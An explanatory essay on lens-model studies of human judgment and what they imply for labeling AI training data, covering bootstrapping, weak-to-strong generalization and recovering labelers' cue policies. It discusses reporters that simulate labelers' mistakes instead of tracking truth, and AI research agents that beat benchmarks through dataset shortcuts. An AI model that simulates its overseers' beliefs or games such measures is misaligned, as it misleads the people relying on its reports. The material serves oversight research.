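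When the developer adds X3 to the cue list, G falls from 0.77 to 0.54, even though the engineer's labels don't change. She seems to know the task fairly well when judged on the shorter list, but the longer list shows that she is missing half of it. A high G therefore shows only that the labeler uses the listed cues well. Similarly, a low R_e doesn't show that soundness is unpredictable, because a predictor that represents X3 can do much better than the visible cues allow.

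Dhami and Mumpower describe R_e as the upper limit of achievement, which is true only when C adds nothing. In Hammond's data, four Rorschach cues predicted IQ with an R_e of 0.479, and the clinicians' median achievement was almost at that limit, at 0.47. When the clinicians also had the record of what patients had said during the test, their median rose to 0.64. The record gave them information outside the four cues, so the limit for those cues no longer applied.

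Correlations between cues can also make G misleading. Suppose test results and polish were correlated at 0.9 and the engineer looked only at polish. The best prediction of the truth would still use only the test results, and G would be 0.9, even though she relied entirely on the wrong cue. Her labels would be nearly as good as if she had read the test results, until someone submitted well-written patches that failed the tests.

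R_s is also easy to misread, because many researchers call it consistency. A low value can mean that the judge is erratic or that the judge steadily follows a rule the regression misses. Hammond and his colleagues later reserved "consistency" for the agreement between repeated judgments of identical cases. In the example, if all the unexplained variance is noise that changes from one rating to the next, the engineer's first and second ratings of the same patches will have a correlation of 0.61. If the correlation is 0.85 instead, then 24 percent of the variance in her ratings is stable but unexplained, and a model trained on her labels could learn that part too. Duplicates are an inexpensive way to estimate how much of a labeler's behavior the list of cues misses.

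The product G·R_e is the achievement of a model that applies the judge's weights without noise. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) use it in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* to compare judges with models of themselves.

### How accurate people's judgments are

Hundreds of studies have used the same equation, so researchers can pool their results. The largest collection, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covers 78 papers from 1954 to 2006 with full or nearly full lens-model statistics. The papers include 259 environments, meaning tasks or experimental settings in which a group of people made judgments. Environments averaged 19 participants and 88 judgments per participant. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies without a criterion and averaged participants' statistics within each environment.

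The revised version of *Determinants of linear judgment*, published in 2008, covers 249 environments from 86 papers. Dhami and Mumpower give its mean achievement as 0.56, compared with 0.55 in the 2007 working paper. The means for the separate parts, and the comparisons below between kinds of task, come from the working paper.

Mean G was 0.81, mean R_s 0.80, mean R_e 0.79 and mean C 0.05. The invented engineer is close to average in G and R_s, and her achievement is low mainly because the visible cues predict soundness so poorly. Even average achievement is modest, since a judge with a correlation of 0.55 ranks two random cases correctly about 69 percent of the time, again assuming bell curves.

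People chose their weights less well when there were more cues. Mean G was 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more. R_s did not vary with the number of cues, so people applied their weights about as steadily with many cues as with few. Mean achievement fell from 0.63 with two cues to 0.51 with more than three. A patch or a chatbot's answer has far more than three visible features, so the lower figures probably apply better to labelers of AI systems.

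Redundancy is the extent to which cues are correlated with one another. It had no significant effect on achievement once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues, R_e and C, though it was still associated with a lower G. Without these controls, mean achievement was 0.61 where the cues were independent and 0.54 where they were highly redundant, but environments with many cues also tended to have redundant ones.

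Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference in mean achievement between experts (0.49) and novices (0.56), but the experts' G was significantly lower (0.68 against 0.83). However, the experts' tasks were less predictable from the listed cues. Their mean C was also higher (0.17 against 0.03), so they may have been using information that the researchers had not listed. After controlling for R_e and C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant effect of expertise on achievement or G, but experts applied their weights more consistently. If this holds for labelers, hiring experts may not make the labels more accurate, and it may make the labelers' mistakes easier for a model to learn.

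In most of these experiments, the researchers gave participants the value of each cue, but an engineer who reads a patch has to find the cues herself. Mean C was 0.13 in the 40 environments where participants had to find the cues, compared with 0.03 where the researchers supplied the values. Among tasks with more than three cues, achievement was also higher when people found the cues themselves (0.62 compared with 0.46). A developer who gives labelers a table of cue values may therefore get a neater regression but a misleading picture of how they normally work.

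Researchers disagree about whether people become more erratic when a task is less predictable. Dhami and Mumpower cite several studies in which people did. Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of only 0.08 between a task's predictability (R_e) and the consistency of people's judgments (R_s) across all 259 environments, but 0.52 in field studies. Labeling is more like the field studies than a laboratory task with two or three cues, so labels may well be noisiest where the visible cues are least informative.

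These averages may overstate labelers' achievement, because participants in 186 of the environments could learn over several blocks of trials, often with feedback. In the 67 environments without such practice, mean achievement was 0.44. Labelers who never find out whether their labels were right are more like the participants in these 67 environments. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded studies with feedback or learning for a similar reason. They found a mean achievement of 0.39 across 49 tasks from 31 studies.

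They then corrected for measurement error and similar problems, which raised mean achievement to 0.45. If a physician gives different answers on different days, or a test measures intelligence imprecisely, the correlation between judgment and criterion will be lower than the correlation between the quantities researchers want to measure.

| Meta-analysis | Environments or tasks | Achievement | G | R_s | R_e |
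|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all (2007 version) | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, no learning (2007 version) | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, uncorrected | 49 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, corrected | 49 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

With the learning studies excluded, the two meta-analyses agree quite well. The corrected figures need some caution because Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann assumed typical reliability values for many judges and tests when the original studies did not report them. They also left C out of their analysis, and the corrected means of the other three parts multiply to 0.53 rather than 0.45, so these means do not describe any single typical judge. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to a developer assessing a set of labels, since the labels still contain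 the labelers' errors.

An earlier, smaller analysis supports this. Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, pooled 43 tasks and found a mean achievement of 0.42. Both this analysis and the 2013 one found the lowest achievement in psychology, at 0.22. In the 2013 analysis, the uncorrected mean was 0.40 in medicine and 0.50 in business. Experts did slightly worse than students before the corrections (0.37 against 0.40) and slightly better afterward (0.47 against 0.46). Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper likewise found that expertise has no clear effect on achievement, although Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann cite the published version as finding a negative effect.

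Achievement varies far more between individual tasks than between these averages. In one study, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgments had essentially no correlation with how long the patients lived. In another, four weather forecasters predicted daily temperatures with an achievement of 0.96. Both groups were judging real cases from their own field. Assuming an average of 0.4 or 0.5 for a new group of labelers could be badly wrong in either direction, so a developer would have to measure their achievement on patches already known to be sound or unsound.

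## Why beating the labelers does not show knowledge of the world

If a trained reporter judges patches of known soundness more accurately than the engineer who labeled its training data, that doesn't show that the reporter knows something about soundness that the engineer doesn't. Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that a simple model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, even if it uses only cues that the person also saw.

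### How a model of a judge beats the judge

People who judge the same case twice often give two different answers. A regression fitted to their judgments gives the same answer both times, because it keeps the weight they put on each cue and drops their inconsistency in applying it. In judgmental bootstrapping, researchers use such a model's predictions in place of the judge's own. The method is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called the bootstrap.

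Such a model has an achievement of G·R_e. For the engineer who overvalues polished explanations, this is 0.77 × 0.60 = 0.46, compared with her own achievement of 0.36. But the model also loses anything she knows beyond the listed cues, so it beats her only if

G·R_e·(1−R_s) > C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The left side is the gain from consistency, and the right side is the loss of unlisted knowledge. For example, the engineer's achievement is 0.54 with her hunch about X3, while that of a model built on test results and polish stays at 0.46.

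In Lewis Goldberg's classic 1970 study of clinicians who read personality-test profiles, models of the clinicians were usually more accurate than the clinicians themselves. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that the models' weights didn't have to come from a judge, because equal weights, and random weights with the right signs, also predicted well.

In the code-patch example, a rule that adds the test score and the polish score with equal weights has a correlation of 0.42 with true soundness. Drawing the two weights at random between 0 and 1 gives an average correlation of 0.39, and about five in eight of the resulting rules beat the engineer. These rules contain no knowledge of how code fails beyond the assumption that good test results and good explanations are both favorable signs, and the assumption about explanations is wrong here.

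Bootstrapping usually helps in real tasks too. Karelaia and Hogarth found that G·R_e averaged 0.64 across their 259 environments, while the judges' achievement averaged 0.55. When they grouped the environments by features such as the number of cues or the judges' expertise, the models did better than the judges in every group. The models' figures are estimates, since only a test on new cases can establish how well a model predicts.

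The model's advantage over the judge was larger when the cues predicted the criterion well and the judge was inconsistent, which agrees with Colin Camerer's 1981 analysis of when bootstrapping works. It was also larger for novices, for people who had no chance to learn the task, and when researchers supplied the cue values. Labelers for AI systems often get no feedback, which favors the model, but they usually have to find the cues themselves, which reduces its advantage.

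Hardy, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,440 people in the United States in *Improving out-of-population prediction* (2025). Each participant estimated the average high temperature in three cities for every month. One group worked alone, and the other could consult temperatures from an American city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city and replaced the estimates with the curve.

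The curves reduced the average error by 0.75°F for people working alone, from 16.1°F, and by 0.63°F for the others, from 12.7°F, or about 5 percent in each case. The gains were largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where people made the largest errors, and there was no clear gain for American cities. Smoothing cannot correct someone who forgets that the seasons are reversed in the Southern Hemisphere, because a curve can be smooth and still make Sydney hottest in July. The only knowledge of the world in the curves was the researchers' assumption that temperatures change gradually over the year.

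### What the two reporters score

In the code-patch example, the human simulator's output is 0.6·X1 + 0.5·X2, and the direct translator's is 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X3. A developer can score both against the truth, where it is known, or against held-out labels, which the same engineer provided but the developer did not use in training.

| | Correlation with the truth | Pairs of patches ranked correctly | Correlation with held-out labels |
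|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer rating the patches again | 0.36 | 62% | 0.61 |
| Equal weights on tests and polish | 0.42 | 64% | 0.78 |
| Human simulator | 0.46 | 65% | 0.78 |
| Direct translator | 0.85 | 82% | 0.42 |

The simulator is more accurate than the engineer even though it overvalues polish exactly as much as she does and doesn't use X3. Higher accuracy than the labeler's is therefore weak evidence that a reporter tracks the world.

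Held-out labels rank the two reporters in the wrong order. A developer who follows standard practice and keeps whichever model best predicts new labels will keep the simulator and discard the translator. Collecting more held-out labels only makes the wrong choice more certain. No reporter can exceed 0.78 on this measure, because the rest of the variation in the labels is noise. The truth has a correlation of only 0.36 with the labels, so in this example a score near 0.78 is a sign that the reporter is simulating the engineer.

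A fairer benchmark than the engineer's accuracy is the accuracy she would have without noise. Random noise doesn't change the covariance between her labels and the truth, but it makes the labels more variable, which lowers the correlation. Dividing her achievement by the square root of the correlation between her repeated ratings corrects for this:

0.36 / √0.61 = 0.46

This is the simulator's score, and the developer can calculate it from duplicates and a set of patches with known soundness, without listing any cues. A score of 0.46 shows only that the reporter is more consistent than the engineer, whereas a reporter that scores 0.85 must be using something else.

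The benchmark also applies to the engineer with the hunch. Her repeated ratings have a correlation of 0.70, so without noise she would reach 0.54 / √0.70 = 0.65, as would a flexible model that learned to predict her hunch. That is above 0.60, the limit for a weighted sum of test results and polish, so beating this limit doesn't prove that a reporter has gone beyond what the labeler noticed.

If several engineers share the labeling, the benchmark has to be the accuracy of their average verdict. A simulator trained on all their labels learns this average, in which one engineer's liking for long comments may cancel another's dislike of them, but the mistakes they share remain. A reporter can also translate on some patches and simulate on others, so even a score well above the benchmark doesn't show how it answers where the labelers are wrong. Finding that out requires tests on disagreement cases.

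### Strong students with weak teachers

AI researchers face a similar puzzle in weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

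PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On 22 language datasets, students related to GPT-4 recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent. When predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

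A reporter that only simulates its labelers can still have a low positive PGR. If we treat the engineer as the teacher and the direct translator as the model trained on correct labels, the teacher ranks 62 percent of pairs correctly, the human simulator 65 percent, and the direct translator 82 percent. The simulator's PGR, calculated from the unrounded percentages, is 0.17. The example is invented, so it doesn't show that the students in the preference task were simulators, but their scores don't rule it out.

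Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. On yes-or-no questions, a student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. The students often agreed noticeably more often than that, so they had copied some of the teacher's errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the teacher's mistakes, even before it had gone through the training data once.

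Because of this, using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop training produced a less accurate student. On the language tasks, stopping when the student was most accurate on the true answers recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the teacher's labels. Developers without true answers cannot find that better stopping point.

### Which errors students copy

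In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled what kind of errors the teacher made. They trained simple classifiers, as teachers and student, on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any teacher exactly. It imitated the teachers so closely that it was barely more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

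They then combined the two kinds of error by flipping some labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as this teacher had been before the flips. It removed the added noise but kept the teacher's own mistakes, so this is judgmental bootstrapping with a different kind of judge.

When the researchers made imitation easier by adding the teacher's answer to the text of each question, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

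Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared real and random labeling errors using medical images. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical pictures and captions, labeled 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or healthy and got 27.2 percent wrong. The researchers trained some student models on these labels and others on correct labels, 27.2 percent of which they had flipped at random. All students also received between 10 and 1,000 correct labels. The researchers scored each student by AUC, the probability that it rates a random cancerous image above a random healthy one.

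| Labels for the tissue images | Student's AUC |
|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP's labels | 0.841–0.854 |
| Correct labels with random flips | 0.938–0.958 |

BiomedCLIP's AUC was about 0.84, and students that learned from it hardly improved on that. Changing the student made little difference, as six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865. Real errors were also worse than random ones on images of skin lesions, by 0.08 to 0.20.

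On chest X-rays the result was reversed, and the students did 0.03 to 0.04 better with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones. Most of the diseases were rare, so randomly flipping 28 percent of the labels created more false cases than there were real ones. BiomedCLIP's labels were more useful because they roughly separated normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Random errors can therefore do harm. The experiment is also weak evidence about whether a more capable student would avoid copying its teacher's mistakes, because these students were much smaller than BiomedCLIP, which has 400 million parameters.

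Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested stronger students and knew which cue misled the teacher. In one of their four image datasets, each kind of bird is usually paired with a particular background, and only 5 percent of the training photographs are exceptions. They trained a weak teacher on such photographs, had it label new ones, and varied how many of the new photographs were exceptions.

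Students improved on their teachers when exceptions were as rare as in the teacher's own training data. The improvement shrank when exceptions were more common, even though more exceptions should show the student that the background doesn't determine the bird. The paper's theory suggests that the extra exceptions came with worse labels, because a teacher's error grows with the square of the difference between the share of exceptions it trained on and the share it has to label. Similarly, adding many polished but faulty patches to the engineer's workload may not teach a reporter to ignore polish if she labels them.

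*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the features *u*, *z* and *v* are each randomly 1 or −1. The teacher outputs 2*u* + *z* + *v*, but the student cannot represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

| If the truth is | Teacher's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
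|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The teacher's labels and the student's answers are identical in both cases, yet the student is worse than its teacher in the first and better in the second. Some correct labels can distinguish the cases, but no amount of unlabeled data can. In the second case, the student improves only because it cannot copy part of the teacher's error. A more capable student that could represent *v* would copy the teacher exactly and lose the improvement.

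### How much of the gain is noise removal

A teacher model may give the same answer every time it labels an example, so it need not be noisy in the way a person is. But if some of its mistakes follow no pattern the student can learn, the student can still average them out like noise. The experiments with randomly flipped labels show that this averaging can account for a large gain, but they don't show how much it contributes when the mistakes are the teacher's own.

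A student's disagreement with its teacher doesn't show whether it has learned about the world. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) links a student's improvement over its teacher to how much the two disagree. In the simplest case, the reduction in mean squared error equals the mean squared disagreement. The human simulator in the code-patch example satisfies this equation without learning anything about X3. It differs from the engineer's labels only by their noise, which has a variance of 0.39, and its mean squared error is 0.89, which is 0.39 lower than her 1.28.

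Several other proposed explanations also don't require the student to know more than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theories in which the student gains from stronger regularization, which penalizes complicated fits, or from stopping training early. Both keep the student from fitting all of the teacher's errors. In the experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), larger students moved closer to an average over possible teachers, as a good simulator of a noisy panel of labelers would.

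The best evidence that students contribute knowledge comes from comparing students. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, although a larger model should be better able to learn them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, and sought to explain how a student with 60 percent accuracy could reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher with 70 percent. It attributed the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks, and students gained more from teachers that were less similar to them. Some of this effect could instead arise because a student has more difficulty copying the errors of a teacher unlike itself.

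The students probably did use some knowledge from their earlier training, but none of these experiments measures how much of the gain came from it. One way to estimate this would be to train many weak teachers on different samples and average their answers, which would remove the errors peculiar to each teacher but keep the ones they share. If a strong student were no more accurate than this average, noise removal would be enough to explain its gain.

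Even a PGR near 1 may not show that a student can overrule a teacher who is often wrong. In *Trust Functions* (2026), some students that learned from a weak teacher's labels did as well as students that learned from correct ones, but only after a filter had removed labels it classified as unreliable. The filter also favored easier examples. These students therefore had mostly correct labels to learn from.

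In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude search for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on the same dataset in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model improved by half a percentage point, within the margin of error.

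The agents also found shortcuts in the other two datasets. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In the programming data, the agents could group solutions by the model that wrote them and learn which groups were usually correct. Predictions based on these patterns can beat the weak teacher without checking any proofs or programs. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the preference data, where they considered such shortcuts less likely.

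Results with weak models as teachers may also overstate how well the same training would work with human labelers. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had no special training in predicting the mistakes of small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

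## How much of a labeler's cue policy can be recovered

With a few hundred of an engineer's ratings, a developer can usually predict how she will rate the next patch. Finding out how much weight she gives each cue is harder, because quite different weights can lead to nearly the same predictions. Her thought process is harder still to identify, because different ways of thinking can produce exactly the same ratings. A developer who wants to correct her labels can't learn from ratings alone, however many there are, which part of her policy is a mistake.

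### Predicting new judgments

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described two judges who estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. He fitted a weighted sum to each judge's estimates and tested it on profiles he had not used in the fitting. Its predictions correlated 0.94 with one judge's estimates and 0.84 with the other's. Both judges rated the same profiles again several days later, which let Hoffman correct for their inconsistency. After the correction, the weighted sum accounted for practically all of the stable variance in one judge's estimates and about 82 percent of it in the other's.

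Family doctors are about as predictable. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of general practitioners in Ireland, fitted a regression to each doctor's judgments of patients with chronic low back pain. On average, the regressions explained 78 percent of the variance in severity ratings and 71 percent in ratings of future disability.

In these studies the researchers decided which cues the judges saw. Prediction is harder when people read freely, and the weights can be unrecoverable even when prediction works. Chen and colleagues fitted one model to all the people rating chatbots' answers, and it ordered 65.8 percent of pairs correctly. But weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only about 0.02.

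### Weights that give nearly the same predictions

The hypothetical engineer from the earlier sections gives test results a weight of 0.6 and the polish of the explanation a weight of 0.5. Suppose a colleague gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.3. Good writing sways the colleague much less, and a developer would like to know which of the two produced a set of labels.

| | Tests and polish independent | Tests and polish correlated at 0.9 |
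|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two policies' predictions | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| Pairs of patches the policies rank in opposite order | 11% | 3% |
| Standard error of each weight, from 100 ratings | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Standard error of the difference between the weights | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The standard error of a weight is the typical size of the error in estimating it. With *n* ratings, a residual variance of 0.39 and a correlation of *r* between the two cues, it is

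√(0.39 / (*n*·(1 − *r*²)))

When the cues have a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs about 526 ratings to estimate each weight as precisely as 100 ratings would allow if the cues were independent.

The ratings still determine the sum of the two weights quite well, with a standard error of 0.06. But the sum is 1.1 for both the engineer and her colleague. They differ in the gap between their weights, which is 0.1 for her and 0.5 for the colleague. These gaps are more than four standard errors apart with independent cues, but only 1.4 with correlated cues.

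Accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values. Decision researchers call this the flat maximum, and it helps explain why equal weights predicted so well for Dawes and Corrigan. This is convenient for anyone who needs only predictions, but it means that accurate predictions are weak evidence that the weights are right.

It also hides errors on unusual patches. Take a patch whose test results are one standard deviation below average and whose polish is two above. The engineer's weights predict a rating of 0.4 standard deviations above average, and her colleague's predict 0.2 below. If the developer estimates the engineer's weights from 100 ratings of patches with correlated cues, the predicted rating for this patch has a standard error of 0.42. The standard error is only 0.09 for a patch one standard deviation above average on both cues. So the predictions are least reliable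 for the badly tested, well-written patches that the engineer is most likely to overrate. The developer needs more ratings of patches where the cues conflict, which are rare in an ordinary sample.

Correlated cues also make the two reporters hard to tell apart. Both use test results, but the human simulator also uses polish, while the direct translator also uses a soundness property that the engineer cannot see. The comparison below assumes that each pair of these three features has the same correlation.

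| Correlation among the three features | Correlation between the reporters' answers | Pairs ranked in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 7% |

In a well-run project, patches that are good in one way tend to be good in others, so a developer who compares the reporters on its patches may conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

### What counts as a weight

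Researchers have several measures of a cue's importance, which agree only when the cues are independent. For the engineer's use of polish, the measures give these values.

| Measure of polish's importance | Cues independent | Cues correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight: change in rating per unit of polish | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standardized weight: the same, in standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.40 |
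| Simple correlation between polish and ratings | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Semipartial correlation: what polish adds to test results | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Her policy is the same in both columns. The simple correlation rises because polished patches now also have good test results, and the semipartial correlation falls because polish gives the developer little information beyond the test results.

Lane, Murphy and Marques (1982), in *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, recommend the raw weight for this reason. They captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation among the cues. The raw weights did not change significantly between patterns, while the other three measures did. With so few people, the experiment could have missed moderate changes in the raw weights, but the argument for using raw weights doesn't depend on the experiment. A developer who wants to know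 how rewriting an explanation would change a rating needs the raw weight. However, the raw weight still has the same large standard error when cues overlap.

Hoffman preferred the relative weight, which is a cue's standardized weight times its simple correlation with the judgments, divided by the variance explained. He was concerned that a regression can give a large weight to a cue uncorrelated with the judgments. In his example, two cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other, and correlations of 0.4 and 0 with the judgments. The regression weights are 0.80 and −0.57, while the relative weights are 1 and 0.

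Such a pattern could arise if an engineer responded to an explanation's useful content, but the developer had listed only its total length and the amount of padding. Length minus padding is a good measure of content, so the regression would give padding a large negative weight. The developer might conclude that the engineer penalizes padding, even if she never notices it. Hoffman's measure avoids that conclusion, but it includes the simple correlation, which shifted with the pattern of cues in the 1982 experiment. The developer can't tell from either the regression weight or Hoffman's measure that the cue the engineer uses is missing from the list.

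### Missing cues and small samples

Omitting a cue leaves some ratings unexplained and shifts part of its weight to any listed cue correlated with it. Suppose the developer measures test results and the length of the explanation, but not its polish, and that length has a correlation of 0.7 with polish and none with test results. If polish has a weight of 0.5, length receives a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, although the engineer pays no attention to it. The model's correlation with her ratings falls only from 0.78 to 0.69, so its predictions remain useful. However, they fail for long, badly written explanations, and telling her to ignore length would not change her ratings.

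A long list of cues reduces this risk but needs more ratings. If ratings were pure noise, a regression with *k* cues and *n* cases would explain about *k*/(*n* − 1) of their variance. The bail study had nine cues and 27 cases for each judge, excluding duplicates and the cases set aside for testing, so its regressions would explain about 35 percent of the variance in random ratings. Testing on new cases would reveal the false fit but would not make the estimate of a labeler's policy more precise. Pooling many labelers' ratings would give a more precise estimate, but only of their average policy.

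### Different rules, the same ratings

In *Weak inference with linear models* (1977), Norman Anderson and James Shanteau criticized researchers who accepted a linear model because its predictions correlated highly with people's judgments. A wrong model's predictions can also correlate highly, so they wanted tests aimed at the places where a model should fail.

Suppose an engineer scores test results and explanations from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores to get her rating. If every combination of scores is equally common, the best weighted sum of the two scores correlates at 0.95 with her ratings. But raising the test score from 1 to 5 adds 4 points to her rating when the explanation scores 1, and 20 points when it scores 5. The weighted sum predicts 12 points in both cases. Comparing these differences makes the multiplication obvious, though it is easy to miss from the overall correlation.

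Hoffman tried to capture such a rule in a counseling psychologist, Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D said that he looked for patterns, paid most attention to extreme scores, and considered some scores in pairs. Hoffman built a model with these features and compared it with a plain weighted sum. After correction for overfitting, the model based on D's description had a correlation of 0.88 with D's ratings, compared with 0.91 for the weighted sum. D may still have used patterns, since Hoffman had to guess their mathematical form and could have guessed wrong.

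Other researchers have found nonlinear use of cues. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic reports that each stockbroker he studied made substantial use of combinations of cues. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed a well-known set of clinicians' judgments collected by Paul Meehl and found that models using the spread of scores within a patient's profile fitted better than the linear model.

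Some rules produce identical judgments, so we can't tell from the judgments which one a labeler uses. Suppose an engineer approves a patch only if it passes its tests and has a clear explanation. She could check the tests first and reject the patch if they fail, or check the explanation first. She could also give half a point for each and approve patches with a full point. All these procedures give the same verdict on every patch. If half the patches pass, half are clearly explained and the two are unrelated, a weighted sum of the two cues has a correlation of 0.82 with her verdicts, close to the average R_s of 0.80 in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis.

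Hoffman compared two formulas, *X* + *Y* and the square root of *X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*, which are equal whenever the sum is positive. Even perfect prediction could not show which one a judge was using. He called a model paramorphic if it reproduces a judge's judgments but leaves open how the judge arrived at them. The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite can be a paramorph of aragonite. Both are calcium carbonate, but their crystal structures differ. Hoffman thought a paramorphic model was enough for scientific purposes, since a model need not resemble anything inside the judge.

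Real judgments leave the same ambiguity. *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement* (Dhami and Harries, 2001) compared regression models of physicians' judgments with a simple heuristic that checks a few cues in order and stops at the first decisive one. The two kinds of model fitted equally well, although they describe very different ways of making a judgment. In a regression, a good value on one cue can make up for a bad value on another, while the heuristic never weighs cues against each other.

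Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared several such rules mathematically and found that sensible ones made identical predictions more often than one might expect, though they still disagreed in 8 to 30 percent of the cases examined. The rules differed less in accuracy when cues were correlated or tasks were unpredictable. A developer can therefore often distinguish two rules by finding cases where they disagree. The three ways of approving a patch agree in every case, so telling them apart would require other evidence, such as a record of which files the engineer opened and when.

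Weights estimated in one project may also be a poor guide to the same person's labels in another. Brunswik thought that people keep in touch with their surroundings by substituting one cue for another as circumstances change. From this, Berndt Brehmer argued in *The psychology of linear judgement models* (1994) that researchers should look for stability in achievement (how accurate the judgments are) rather than in weights. An engineer who reads test results where they exist, and comments where they don't, might be equally accurate in two projects while her weights differ completely. The stable raw weights in the 1982 experiment don't rule this out, because that experiment changed only the correlations among the cues.

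### Asking labelers what they do

A labeler's own account might help to choose between models that fit equally well. In Hoffman's method, judges divide 100 points among the cues by importance. One of his two judges of intelligence gave points that closely matched the fitted weights, but the other's points differed widely from them on three of the nine cues. Psychologist D gave too many points to both of his paired cues, and the fitted weights reproduced his ratings more closely than his stated weights did.

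*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed research of this kind and found that judges commonly overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

Reilly and Doherty found in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) that people do better when they only have to recognize their own weights, but recognition has limits too. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from those of other doctors. They were no better at recognizing the policy they had stated than the one derived statistically. In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at. Their choices resembled their ratings of each item's influence but not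 the weights in their judgments, so doctors may know what they attend to without knowing how much it affects them.

A mismatch between a labeler's stated weights and the fitted weights doesn't necessarily mean that the labeler lacks insight, because the fitted weights can be wrong. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) gives an example. Rakow and his colleagues used a formula with seven cues to generate applicants' chances of being offered a university place, then analyzed its output with the regression they used for human judges. The regression found only five cues that mattered. If a person had produced the same output and accurately reported using seven cues, the researchers would have concluded that this person overestimated the number.

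Researchers can also ask about the wrong thing. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to take the one on the right, but said they had chosen by quality. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that the shoppers looked from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, their explanation was accurate, because they were comparing quality, and position affected their choices only by setting the order of comparison. A regression on position would predict those choices well but would not show that the shoppers were comparing quality.

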